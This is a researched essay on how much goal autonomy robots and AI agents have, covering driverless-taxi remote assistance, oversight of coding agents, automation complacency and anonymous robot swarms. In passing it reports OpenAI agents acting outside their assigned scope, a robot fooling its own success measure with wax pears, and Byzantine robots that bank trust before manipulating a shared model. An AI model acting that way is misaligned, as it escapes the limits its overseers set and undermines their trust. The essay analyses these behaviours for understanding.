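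Colas and colleagues also describe rules that don't rely on progress alone. Some systems favour goals of intermediate difficulty, but a goal that depends on luck still looks intermediate however long the robot practises. Others favour goals unlike those already tried. One system multiplies learning progress by the failure rate to steer the agent away from what it already does well. In the example, this would cut the share for touching the block from 4.8 to 0.4 per cent.

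Combining several measures may be better than trusting one. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* argues that existing intrinsic rewards each fail in characteristic ways, but that some could make up for the weaknesses of others. *tinyDSM* (2026), a design for a miniature robot with little computing power, uses a combination of this kind. It calculates the robot's motivation to practise a skill as

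motivation = novelty × progress × difficulty.

Because the three factors are multiplied together, a skill that scores zero on any of them gets no motivation. The design is meant to keep the robot from getting stuck on one skill or permanently neglecting another in its knowledge graph, a stored network of skills.

In all these systems, the robot chooses its goals using a rule that a person chose. The arm started stacking without being told to, but a person had decided that it should pursue improvement. An engineer could change the software in an afternoon so that the robot chooses goals for their novelty instead of for the progress it makes on them.

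A person usually fixes more than the rule. Colas and colleagues list four things that an agent might learn for itself: how to describe goals, which descriptions count as valid goals, which goal to pick, and how to score success. They count an agent as autotelic even if it only picks its goals. In most of the work they survey, engineers had decided the rest, for instance by treating every position within the gripper's reach as a valid goal and measuring success by distance from the goal.

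A few agents learn from camera images which scenes they could try to bring about and how to judge whether they have succeeded. But they tend to pick goals close to what they have already seen. An algorithm called IMAGINE recombines parts of sentences that describe familiar goals to produce goals the agent has never encountered. Colas and colleagues report that this improved the agent's exploration and its ability to handle new goals.

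### Goals under a human purpose

A robot that practises whatever it is improving at may become very good at things nobody wants. Left alone in a kitchen, it might spend a week learning to roll oranges off the table. In *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024), Baldassarre and colleagues propose that people should set a purpose and leave the robot to find goals that serve it. A purpose is what people want the robot to learn, do or avoid, stated without referring to a particular place or set of objects.

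One example of a purpose is "one to three fruits in a container". In one home this might mean apples in a basket, and in another, pears in a carrier bag. The robot has to work out which goal fits its surroundings and then learn how to achieve it.

To make this precise, they assign a value to each situation that a purpose covers. The robot has its own internal version of the purpose, a mission, and takes its values from the person's:

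value of m to the robot = value of f(m) to the person,

where m is a situation as the mission represents it and f matches it to the corresponding situation in the person's purpose. If the person gives three apples a value of 1 and one apple a value of 0.5, so does the robot. The equation makes the two agree only if the robot and the person are thinking of the same state of the world, which is not certain because they perceive it through different senses. A robot that mistook wax pears for real ones could fill the bag with wax and give itself full marks.

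Besides its missions, the robot has needs that its designer builds in, which can include safety, energy, human company and curiosity. In one of the framework's hypothetical scenarios, contact with a charger has a value of 1 minus the battery level, so it is worth 0.7 to a robot with 30 per cent charge and almost nothing to one nearly full. When the robot comes out of its box it has no mission, so it looks for a smiling person during the day and goes to the charger when it runs low. Its owner then gives it a mission, for example by praising it when it does the right thing.

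These motives can conflict, and the framework allows two ways to resolve the conflict. One is to rank the motives strictly, so that, for example, the robot must fully satisfy the need not to hurt anyone before cleaning the house counts at all. The other is to weight the motives and trade them off against each other. The weights can change with the circumstances, so that safety matters more when children or animals are nearby.

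The robot may also create new missions, but only as means to its existing needs and missions. The scheme deliberately leaves the ultimate ends to the designer and the user, so it still depends on people choosing a good purpose, the step that worried Wiener. Baldassarre and colleagues make a theoretical case, using definitions, proofs of the conditions under which a robot's purposes match a person's, and imagined scenarios. The European Union is funding PILLAR-Robots, a project that attempts to put the scheme into practice. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the project plans to validate demonstrators at level five on a nine-level scale of technological readiness, which means testing them in a realistic environment.

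*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) turns part of the idea into a working design. A person states a purpose aloud, and software converts the speech to text. The robot identifies the objects in front of it, and a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) picks out the relevant ones. The robot then concentrates its exploration on those objects. If someone told it to put the fruit away, for example, it would experiment with the oranges and the bowl rather than the curtains. The language model does not choose which skill the robot learns next.

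### Subgoals from a language model

Language models can also direct a robot that isn't curious. For example, someone might ask the robot to clear the table. The language model receives the request, a description of what the robot's camera shows and a list of movements the robot can make. It replies with a series of subgoals, such as picking up the nearest cup, carrying it to the sink and coming back for the plates. A separate controller moves the arm to carry out each one. If the cup slips, the robot can report the failure to the model and get a new list.

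Each subgoal is there because it helps to clear the table, even though nobody typed it in and it may be quite ingenious. Samuel would have recognised these subgoals as the subsidiary intentions he was happy to grant a machine.

Older robots divided up work in a similar way without language. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level program sets a sequence of goals for a lower-level one in order to maximise the reward for the whole task. Colas and colleagues do not count methods for discovering subgoals as autotelic when the higher goal comes from outside. By the same reasoning, a robot is not autotelic if its language model only breaks requests into steps.

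A simple way to tell the two kinds of robot apart is to leave them without a task. A curious robot finds something to practise, while one that only breaks requests into steps waits for the next request. A designer could make the difference less clear by prompting the language model for things worth learning. The robot would then have a source of new goals, though these would depend on the designer's prompt and the model's training text.

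How much the model has to decide also depends on the wording of the request, as it did when the guard told the patrol robot to keep the building safe. If someone says "put the red cup in the sink", the model has almost nothing to decide except how to get there. A request to "make the flat nice for my mother" also requires it to choose whether nice means tidy, warm or full of flowers.

### How much goal autonomy each design has

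| Design | What people fix | What the robot chooses | What it does without a request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIBO on the play mat | Its movements, its sensors and the reward for better prediction | Which actions to explore | Explores |
| Autotelic agent with a fixed range of goals | The range, the scoring and the rule for picking | Which goal to practise | Practises |
| Autotelic agent that learns its goals | How it learns goals and picks among them | Its goals and how to score them | Practises, sometimes at goals nobody listed |
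| Robot under the purpose framework | Its purpose, its needs and their priorities | Concrete goals that fit the place it is in | Follows its built-in needs and any mission it already has |
| Language-model planner | The request and the available movements | The steps | Waits |

The language-model planner has the least goal autonomy, and hardly any when the request is precise. AIBO is hard to rank because nobody set it a task, but it had no explicit goals to choose between. An autotelic agent with a fixed range of goals has some goal autonomy, about as much as a pupil who may pick any exercise in the textbook. Agents that learn their own goals and how to score them have the most. The purpose framework deliberately restricts this freedom so that the robot is useful to someone.

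None of the robots in the table can revise the rule that makes one goal more attractive than another. For example, none could give up improving its skills because it had come to care about a tidy kitchen, which would be the last stage in the patrol robot example. Whether a robot's goals can be its own if the rule for choosing them came from someone else depends on how the dispute over Mele's implanted values is resolved.

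Even a robot that follows a fixed rule can be hard to predict, because what it practises next depends on everything it has tried so far. Colas and colleagues warn that the range of possible behaviour may quickly become too large for an experimenter to follow. This makes such agents hard to test, since nobody can design the tests in advance. Colas and colleagues suggest that people should also examine a trained agent in person, by setting it goals and seeing what it is good at.

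## How far has human direction already receded?

Robots that choose what to practise are still mostly research projects, and robots in paid work are often much less independent. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, excludes the large majority of industrial robots from its assessment of autonomous robots because they follow scripts or people steer them remotely. A scripted welding arm runs without an operator, but an engineer chose every movement in advance.

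The best-documented cases of people giving less direction are driverless taxis, which are robots, and coding agents, which are software that writes, runs and corrects other programs.

### Driverless taxis and their remote staff

Waymo, a sister company of Google, had 3,500 vehicles by June 2026 and provided more than 500,000 paid trips a week in 11 American cities, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). Nobody sits at the wheel, but when a car meets something ambiguous, its software sends a question to a pool of remote agents. An agent trained for that kind of question answers it or suggests a path, and the software decides whether to use the advice. The agent then returns to the pool and doesn't watch the cars between questions.

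Most of the driverless-vehicle companies covered by these sources let staff advise a vehicle but not drive it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and several taxi companies described their arrangements in letters to the American senator Edward Markey. Wong interviewed remote staff at the Chinese company Pony.ai for *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, describes Baidu's Apollo Go in an undated account.

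| Company | What remote staff may do | Can they drive the vehicle? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | No, but a special team can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the car a short way | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's | No |
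| Aurora | Give information and advice | No |
| Pony.ai | Send guidance, such as another route | No |
| Apollo Go | Help when the system needs it | Yes |

In its February letter, Waymo said it had never used the 2 mph prompt outside training. Some cars called "robotaxis" have a person at the wheel. All of Tesla's robotaxis in California still have safety drivers, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*.

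Sheridan's ladder of automation has no level for the usual arrangement, in which a person recommends an action and the computer approves it. Level 5 describes the reverse.

### How often do the cars need help?

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven self-driving car companies in February 2026 how often their cars needed human help, and all seven refused to answer, his office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. His staff argue that cars which often need help are less autonomous than their makers claim. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests would reveal little, because its cars ask for context even when they could confidently proceed, and usually resolve the question before anybody answers. It also said that requests per mile had fallen considerably. That may be true, and Waymo could support it by publishing the rate of requests and the rate of answers that changed what the car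 did, but it withheld both as trade secrets.

Staffing figures give only a rough limit on how much human help each ride can receive. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any moment for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent, and more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, so even if they were never idle, they could average less than two minutes per ride. But an exchange takes only seconds, so the figures are compatible with anything from no requests on most rides to several on every ride.

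Wong reports a much lower estimate from Goldman Sachs of six vehicles per remote worker across the industry, rising to 26 by 2035. The two ratios probably count different things. Staffing one position day and night takes about four full-time employees, which would bring Waymo's ratio down to about ten vehicles per employee. Goldman's count may also include other remote jobs.

Test data can't supply the missing information either. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go...*, a campaign group's reading of California's figures for 2025, gives how far cars drove in testing before the computer disengaged. Waymo's went nearly 20,000 miles, Zoox's 60,000 and Nuro's less than 700. A request to remote staff doesn't count as a disengagement, so these figures leave out the help Markey was asking about.

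Staff recollections offer some evidence of a trend. A former safety operator told Wong that in 2021 a Pony.ai test car might need five or six takeovers a day. A colleague remembered that cars used to stop behind a parked vehicle and wait for guidance, but now they usually drive around it. Staff now spend more of their time on passengers, reminding them about seat belts or calming someone frightened by a U-turn. These are employees' recollections of one company, but they fit Waymo's claim about its own cars.

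### When the answer is late or wrong

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the state's public utilities regulator that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a human agent to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the reply. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual number, replies slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later.

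Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stop in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars after the rest. Waymo cautioned that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, and that it can't always tell whether the help was necessary.

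A small remote staff is enough only if cars get into difficulty at different times. The power cut made many cars request help with the same problem at once, and all of Waymo's agents on duty worldwide would have amounted to about one for every twelve cars in the area. Pony.ai had a similar problem in Beijing one evening in September 2025, when its cars pulled over because of hail and one operator spent hours checking on vehicles and phoning passengers. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a blackout area, which gives the cars more context so that they request help less often.

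A prompt answer can also be wrong. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles in all passed the bus.

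Markey's office takes the case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice, and asks whether a slow connection or an agent without an American driving licence was to blame. This agent was in Michigan. Those concerns apply more to Waymo's agents in the Philippines, about half the total, who need only a local licence and have a slower connection (typically 250 milliseconds each way, against 150 from the American centres). A more likely weakness is the kind of help the car requested. Software can check a suggested path against its sensor data and reject one that would hit a cyclist. It has much less to check an answer against when the car requested help because the software couldn't determine the answer itself.

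### Humanoids

It can be hard to tell whether a person is steering a humanoid robot. The company 1X sells a home robot called NEO and openly uses teleoperation to train it, according to *Are humanoid robots really ready*. An expert controls the robot remotely to show it how to do a job, which produces data for later versions. A stranger may therefore be operating the robot as it folds a buyer's laundry. humanoid.guide's *Robotics Summit Report Flags Humanoid Teleoperation Limits* relays, at third hand, a news agency's observation that a person standing off to the side was steering NEO at a summit in Boston.

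No public figure seems to exist for the share of humanoid robots' work that people still control. A video of a robot loading a dishwasher is therefore weak evidence of autonomy unless the company discloses who, if anyone, was controlling it.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Software leaves better records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use the company's AI model, Claude, in two settings. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, researchers could follow whole sessions. They also studied a sample of 998,481 single actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, which covered more kinds of work but didn't show how one action led to the next. Claude classified the records because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

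Claude Code asks permission for each action by default, but a user can switch on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also increased. People with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

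Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each step but keep watching and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the numbers could have other explanations. Some interruptions may replace refusals, since a user who no longer approves each step has to stop the agent to object. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. And only enthusiasts reach 750 sessions in a few months, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between enthusiasts and other users. The study also doesn't count the mistakes that nobody interrupted, which would be the best test of how well users catch them.

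The agent also limits its own independence by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for these stops (35 per cent) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions).

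The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back somewhat. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

In the wider sample, a human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of actions. That figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a human who wasn't there. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions, some of which may have been tests. Humans were involved less often in complex work (67 per cent of actions), which may have needed more checking, than in the simplest work (87 per cent). All the data come from one company's customers, and nearly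 half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to test for and undo.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the latest reliable value is about 12 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

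Anthropic compared an earlier METR estimate with its own turn lengths and concluded that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle, although it warned that the two can't be compared directly. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the METR estimate is for tasks that agents fail half the time, and a user with a real database to protect has good reason to supervise such an agent more closely.

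The programmer Simon Willison argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep agents safe. He prefers a newer setting in which Claude Code runs without constant human approval, though he notes that it still lets some damaging actions through. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an approval rate of 93 per cent. That figure doesn't appear in Anthropic's account of its study, and it wouldn't by itself prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval.

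Agents can also go beyond what anyone approved. In August 2026, METR reported that a large group of OpenAI's software agents had acted outside its assigned scope the month before (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*).

### Why stepping in gets harder

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why handing work to a machine makes the remaining human work harder. She was writing about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, along with the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

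1. People lose skills they don't use, so an operator who rarely takes control does it worse.
2. An operator who has been controlling a process knows its present state and what is likely to happen next. One who has only been watching has to work this out first, often in a hurry.
3. People can't keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens.
4. The machine usually needs help when something unusual is going on, which calls for more skill than ordinary running, not less.

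Operators get less practice as their machines improve, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

Experiments support parts of this. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 24 volunteers fly a simulator. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with faults on the engine gauges, and they had to catch any faults it missed. They caught about 33 per cent of these when the system's reliability stayed the same, and about 82 per cent when it alternated between high and low. People seem to check a machine less when its performance gives them no reason to revise their opinion of it. The problem largely disappeared in a second experiment, where watching the system was the only task, so competition for attention mattered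 as well as trust.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how people perform after automation fails. People chose routes with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, and then the system failed. Those who had relied on it more heavily understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people passively receiving answers instead of actively working them out. People who had kept making some of the decisions themselves lost less understanding.

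Waymo's system avoids some of these problems. Its agents don't watch screens on which little happens, and answering a narrow question requires less knowledge than taking the wheel at speed. But an agent who joins a scene for a few seconds hasn't seen what led up to it, and depends on the car asking the right question. Waymo retrains its agents every six months, the sort of investment Bainbridge recommended.

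A decline in operators' skill may take longer to appear. The Pony.ai operator who remembers five or six takeovers a day had been a driving instructor, then spent more than a year inside the test cars before he moved to a desk. New recruits train for about a month, then spend about six months beside an experienced colleague, on cars that need help less and less often. Bainbridge worried about the same generational change in process plants, where the operators watching the new machines had learned their skills by running the old ones by hand.

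The rise in interruptions of coding agents is some evidence that users are still paying attention. But the data cover only a few months, and a programmer can interrupt an agent often while understanding less and less of the code it has written.

### Where today's machines stand

The teleoperated NEO is at the first stage of the patrol robot's story, because a person chooses its movements. Apollo Go's cars return to that stage when a remote driver takes over. A scripted industrial robot is closer to the second stage, since it runs alone but follows a course that somebody set.

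Driverless taxis are at the second stage or slightly past it. A passenger chooses the destination and the company decides where the cars may operate, but the car picks its own route and manoeuvres. Coding agents reach the third stage when someone gives them a loose aim, such as making a website faster, and leaves them to find the steps. The same agent is at the second stage when someone gives it a precise instruction to change one line. Whenever it stops to offer a choice of approaches, it returns part of the planning to the user.

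There is no good evidence that any deployed machine has reached the fourth stage by revising its final goal. A car that rejects a suggested path is still going where the passenger asked. OpenAI's agents left their assigned scope in July, but an agent can break the limits on a task while still pursuing the task's aim. Developers change the goals of deployed machines through software updates, which are a form of human direction.

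Such a change would also be hard to recognise in an agent built on a language model. It has instructions in ordinary words and habits from its training, and it isn't clear which of these, if any, is its final goal.

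## How does anonymity differ from autonomy in a population of robots?

Autonomy depends on who directs a machine while it runs, and anonymity on whether anyone can tell which machine it is, or whose it is. An engineer can change either without changing the other. A driverless taxi is autonomous because it picks its own manoeuvres, but its number plate identifies it. Twenty identical toy cars that respond to one radio handset are not autonomous, since they all turn left when a child presses the lever. They are anonymous, however, because if one knocks over a vase, nobody can tell afterwards which one did it.

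Computer scientists have studied indistinguishable robots mostly in theory. They ask what a group could do if its members had no names, no leader and hardly any memory. Their theorems help explain why almost every real machine has a serial number.

### Look, compute, move

The usual starting point is the kind of system that Suzuki and Yamashita described in *Distributed Anonymous Mobile Robots* (1999). Each robot is a point on an endless flat plane and repeats three steps:

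1. Look: it takes a snapshot of where all the robots are.
2. Compute: it applies its rule to the snapshot and gets a destination.
3. Move: it travels towards that destination.

The robots share no coordinate system. Each measures from its own position, using its own unit of length and its own compass, so one robot's north may be another's south-west.

*Two-Robot Computational Landscape* (2025) lists the other assumptions separately. The robots are

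- autonomous, with no central controller or outside supervisor;
- identical, with the same appearance and no identifiers;
- homogeneous, all running the same program;
- silent, with no way to send each other messages;
- oblivious, with no memory of earlier cycles.

The robots are autonomous only in a narrow sense, since they have operational autonomy but no goal autonomy. Painting numbers on them would make them identifiable without changing how autonomous they are.

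*Universal Dancing by Luminous Robots under Sequential Schedulers* (2025) defines anonymous robots as having neither internal nor external identifiers. A number stored only in a robot's memory can affect what the robot does but doesn't help a person watching identify it. A number painted on the robot's back does help the person, but the robot's program can't use it unless the robot can read it.

Asahiro and Yamashita (2023) point out in *Minimum algorithm sizes for the gathering and related problems* that robots with different rules can behave as if they had different identifiers, and vice versa. Two otherwise identical robots are therefore no longer interchangeable if only one of them has had the latest software update.

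The model must also include the timing of the robots' actions. In the fully synchronous version, all the robots go through the cycle together. In the semi-synchronous version, any selection of them may act in a given round, as long as each robot keeps getting turns. In the asynchronous version, a robot may act on a snapshot that is already out of date. Theorists usually imagine an opponent who chooses the timing to cause as much trouble as possible, because a rule that works against this opponent will also work with ordinary delays.

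A rule that works without memory from any starting arrangement has a useful property called self-stabilisation. If a gust of wind scatters the robots, they carry on from wherever they land, because they have no stored plan that could now be wrong.

### Why identical robots stay identical

Suppose that two identical robots stand on opposite sides of a circular track, both facing clockwise, and need to choose a leader. Blin, Potop-Butucaru and Tixeuil (2007), in *On the Self-stabilization of Mobile Robots in Graphs*, prove that they may never manage it. The proof goes like this:

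1. At the start, both robots are in the same internal state and have the same view of the track.
2. They run the same deterministic rule, meaning one that always gives the same result for the same input. Both therefore choose the same action.
3. They act at the same moment, so afterwards they are again in the same state with the same view.
4. The same reasoning applies to the next step and to every step after it.
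5. A leader would have to be in a different state from its follower, and the two robots are never in different states. Neither can become leader.

More memory would not help. Blin and colleagues allow each robot unlimited memory and unlimited space to leave notes along the track, but both robots remember the same things and write the same notes. A cleverer program would not help either, because the proof doesn't depend on what the program is. The robots can't give themselves different names, since choosing different names would break the symmetry just as choosing a leader would.

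Robots on a plane have the same difficulty when their arrangement has certain kinds of mirror symmetry. Gan Chaudhuri and Mukhopadhyaya (2012) prove in *Leader Election and Gathering for Asynchronous Transparent Fat Robots without Chirality* that no rule can put such robots in an order that they all agree on. If four robots stand at the corners of a rectangle, any description one robot finds for itself, such as "the corner with the long side on its left", also fits the robot diagonally opposite. In a lopsided arrangement, a robot's position can serve as its name. For example, three robots at the corners of a triangle with sides of three different lengths could all agree that the one facing the longest side is the leader.

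The proof assumes that the robots are alike in every respect and act at the same time, so a small practical difference can make it inapplicable. Blin and colleagues found such a difference in networks that have no loops and whose links carry traffic in only one direction at a time, like a corridor too narrow for two robots to pass. Two robots with the same number eventually meet at a junction, where they can act one after the other, and the first to act picks a new number.

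Choosing a leader is easy when each computer already has a unique number. *Pushing Boundaries* (Radhakrishnan, Zheng and Marin, 2024) describes a standard method for computers joined in a ring. Each computer sends its number to its neighbour, which passes on the higher of that number and its own. Only the highest number travels all the way round, and the computer that gets its own number back becomes the leader. If the numbers are 3, 8, 5 and 1, the leader is computer 8. In a ring without identifiers, no deterministic method can choose a leader.

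### Two robots at 0 and 10

Meeting can be hard for two anonymous robots. If one is at position 0 on a line and the other is at position 10, facing each other, each detects another robot 10 units straight ahead. They have no shared left or right, so a rule such as "meet at the left-hand end" would refer to a different place for each robot.

| Rule | If both move at once | If they take turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
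| Go to the midpoint | They meet at 5 | The gap halves with each move and never closes |
| Go to the other robot | They swap places for ever | They meet on the first move |
| Robot 1 stays, robot 2 goes to it | They meet at 0 | They meet at 0 on robot 2's first turn |

Under the midpoint rule with turns, the first robot moves from 0 to 5, then the second from 10 to 7.5, then the first to 6.25. After *n* moves the gap is

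10 ÷ 2ⁿ,

which is less than 0.01 after ten moves but never zero. Robots with bodies would bump into each other long before that, so for an ordinary meeting the difference hardly matters. It matters more when the robots have to settle something that can't be nearly right, such as which of them goes through a door first.

Each of the two anonymous rules works under only one of the two kinds of timing. The third rule works under both because its robots are numbered and so have different jobs.

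Suzuki and Yamashita proved that no other anonymous rule would do better. Two oblivious robots with no shared sense of direction have no deterministic rule that guarantees a meeting in the semi-synchronous model. An argument along the lines of *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) shows why:

1. Suppose that the robots' compasses point in opposite directions and their units of length are equal. Each then has exactly the same view as the other, wherever the two of them stand.
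2. If both move, they therefore make the same move in opposite directions. They can meet only at the midpoint.
3. If only one moves, they can meet only if it goes all the way to the other.
4. The opponent knows the rule. When the rule would send a robot to the midpoint, the opponent lets just one robot move. When it would send a robot anywhere else, including to the other robot, the opponent lets both move. Either way, they don't meet.
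5. The robots still have identical views afterwards, so the opponent can do this for ever. It alternates which robot moves alone, so both keep getting turns.

Three or more robots can do better than two if they start in different places and can tell how many robots occupy a spot. Two robots are always symmetric, but Défago, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues (2016) explain in *Fault and Byzantine Tolerant Self-stabilizing Mobile Robots Gathering* that a larger group either stays symmetric until its robots meet or loses its symmetry, and then the robots can move to one place one at a time.

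Adding almost anything to the two robots removes the difficulty. If they share a compass, both can go to whichever starting place is further north. If they have memory, a robot that reaches the midpoint alone can wait there for the other. In *Rendezvous under Variable Disorientation* (2026), the robots carry lights that can show a few colours. A robot changes colour when it moves to the midpoint, and its new colour and the shorter distance then make it stay there until the other arrives. These robots meet in finite time, as long as neither takes a snapshot while the other is moving.

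Asahiro and Yamashita study how many different rules a group of robots needs to complete a task from any starting arrangement. Gathering at one point takes two rules, however many robots there are. Forming an arbitrary pattern takes as many rules as there are robots, so each robot needs, in effect, its own identifier.

### Tossing a coin

The symmetry proof assumes that the same input always produces the same action, which isn't true of robots that can toss coins. Suppose that whenever one of the two robots gets a turn, it tosses a coin, goes to the other robot on heads and stays put on tails. If only one has a turn, they meet with probability 1/2. If both do, they meet when exactly one coin lands heads, which also has probability 1/2. Whatever the timing, the chance that they are still apart after *k* rounds is

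(1/2)ᵏ,

or less than one in a thousand after ten. The opponent can still choose who moves but can't predict the coins. Défago and colleagues prove that chance makes gathering possible for two robots even under very unfair timing, and for three or more if no robot has to wait indefinitely while others take turns.

Robots can also use chance to name themselves. If 24 robots each pick a number between one and a million, the probability that any two pick the same one is about 0.03 per cent. But they need a further check to confirm that all the numbers are different. When a computer in a ring receives its own number, the message may have come all the way round, or another computer may have picked the same number. The computer could distinguish the two cases by counting the message's steps if it had the total number of computers. The best-known random method for electing a leader in an anonymous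 ring requires that total.

### Cheap to replace, hard to single out

Indistinguishable robots are convenient because any of them can take the place of any other. An operator who loses three in a flood can add three more without telling the rest which robots were replaced. Gan Chaudhuri and Mukhopadhyaya recommend large groups of cheap robots for hostile places because such groups withstand breakdowns better than one expensive machine. *Autonomous Mobile Robots on a Computing Field* (2026) points out that any extra ability has to go into every robot, which makes each one more expensive and less disposable.

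It is easy to paint a number on a robot, but somebody has to make sure that no two robots get the same one. Asahiro and Yamashita note that as the number of identifiers grows, managing them becomes a highly centralised task. This conflicts with the main attraction of such a group, which is that it needs no central control.

Anonymity makes it hard to stop a single robot that misbehaves. A command such as "robot 7, stop" has no effect if no robot is number 7, and a radio command without an address goes to every robot. The operator could describe the robot by its position, as "the one nearest the door", but two robots may be equally near. An oblivious robot would also forget the order by its next cycle, so the reliable way to stop it is to pick it up by hand.

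In the standard model, the other robots can't distinguish a robot that has crashed from one that is waiting for its turn. Giving the robots identifiers doesn't solve this problem. If robot 2 breaks down in the two-robot example, robot 1 waits at 0 forever. Asahiro and Yamashita prove that if one robot may crash, no set of rules can guarantee that all the robots will gather at one point, even if each robot has a different rule.

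A robot that keeps working but does the wrong thing is worse than one that stops. Computer scientists call a machine Byzantine if it departs from its intended behaviour in any way, whether because of a loose wire or a hack. Défago and colleagues show that when one of three robots is Byzantine, the other two can't be sure of meeting, even if they can make random choices and all three take turns in a fixed order.

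For the related problem of getting computers to agree on a value, Asahiro and Yamashita cite a result that puts a figure on the usefulness of names. If up to *f* of the computers are Byzantine and all of them work in step, agreement requires at least

3*f* + 1

different identifiers. One bad computer therefore makes four identifiers necessary. A hundred computers that shared three identifiers between them could not guarantee agreement, but four computers with a name each could.

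### Excluding faulty robots from a swarm

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tested a remedy on real robots. Up to 24 small wheeled robots estimated what share of the tiles was white on a black and white floor 1.9 metres square. The correct answer was 25 per cent. Each robot wandered at random, sampled the floor once a second and exchanged data with robots within 10 centimetres. Up to nine were Byzantine and always reported that no tiles were white. A robot might do this in practice if it got stuck on a black tile or had a loose screw near its sensor.

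The robots kept a shared record of all their messages on a blockchain, a ledger of which every robot holds a copy and which no single robot can secretly alter. A program stored on the ledger ran a small economy:

1. Every robot received some tokens at the start, then further payments at longer and longer intervals.
2. Sending an estimate cost 40 tokens.
3. When the program had collected as many estimates as there were robots, it rejected those more than 20 percentage points from the swarm's current average.
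4. Robots with accepted estimates got their 40 tokens back and divided the tokens of the rejected robots among themselves.

If the program rejected three estimates out of sixteen, for example, each of the other thirteen robots gained about nine tokens. A robot that kept sending bad estimates soon couldn't afford to send any more.

With nine Byzantine robots among 24, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. A plain average of all the robots' reports would have given about 15.6 per cent white, an error of more than nine points. Simulated swarms of up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, also stayed accurate. However, two sound robots in one long simulation earned much less than the others because they had sent poor estimates before they had seen enough of the floor.

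Strobel and colleagues' swarm had no central controller, but its members were not anonymous to each other. To take part, each robot had to register an address on the ledger, which the program used to track the robot's tokens. The robots looked alike to a person watching, but none could deny the messages it had sent. Excluding a robot only silenced it, and the robot kept driving around the floor. This is harmless in a survey of tiles but would not be if the robot were carrying bricks.

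Strobel and colleagues acknowledged that the number of robots in their experiments was fixed at the start, and that the ledger is no longer trustworthy if more than half of the robots are Byzantine. They also warned that cleverer Byzantine robots could get around their simple program.

A record of past behaviour can help an attacker that behaves well for a while. In a later experiment, reported in *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024), robots trained a shared model and earned tokens for useful contributions. Some Byzantine robots began by contributing good work to save up tokens and later spend them on manipulating the model. They consistently earned more than the sound robots, especially when there were at least three Byzantine robots.

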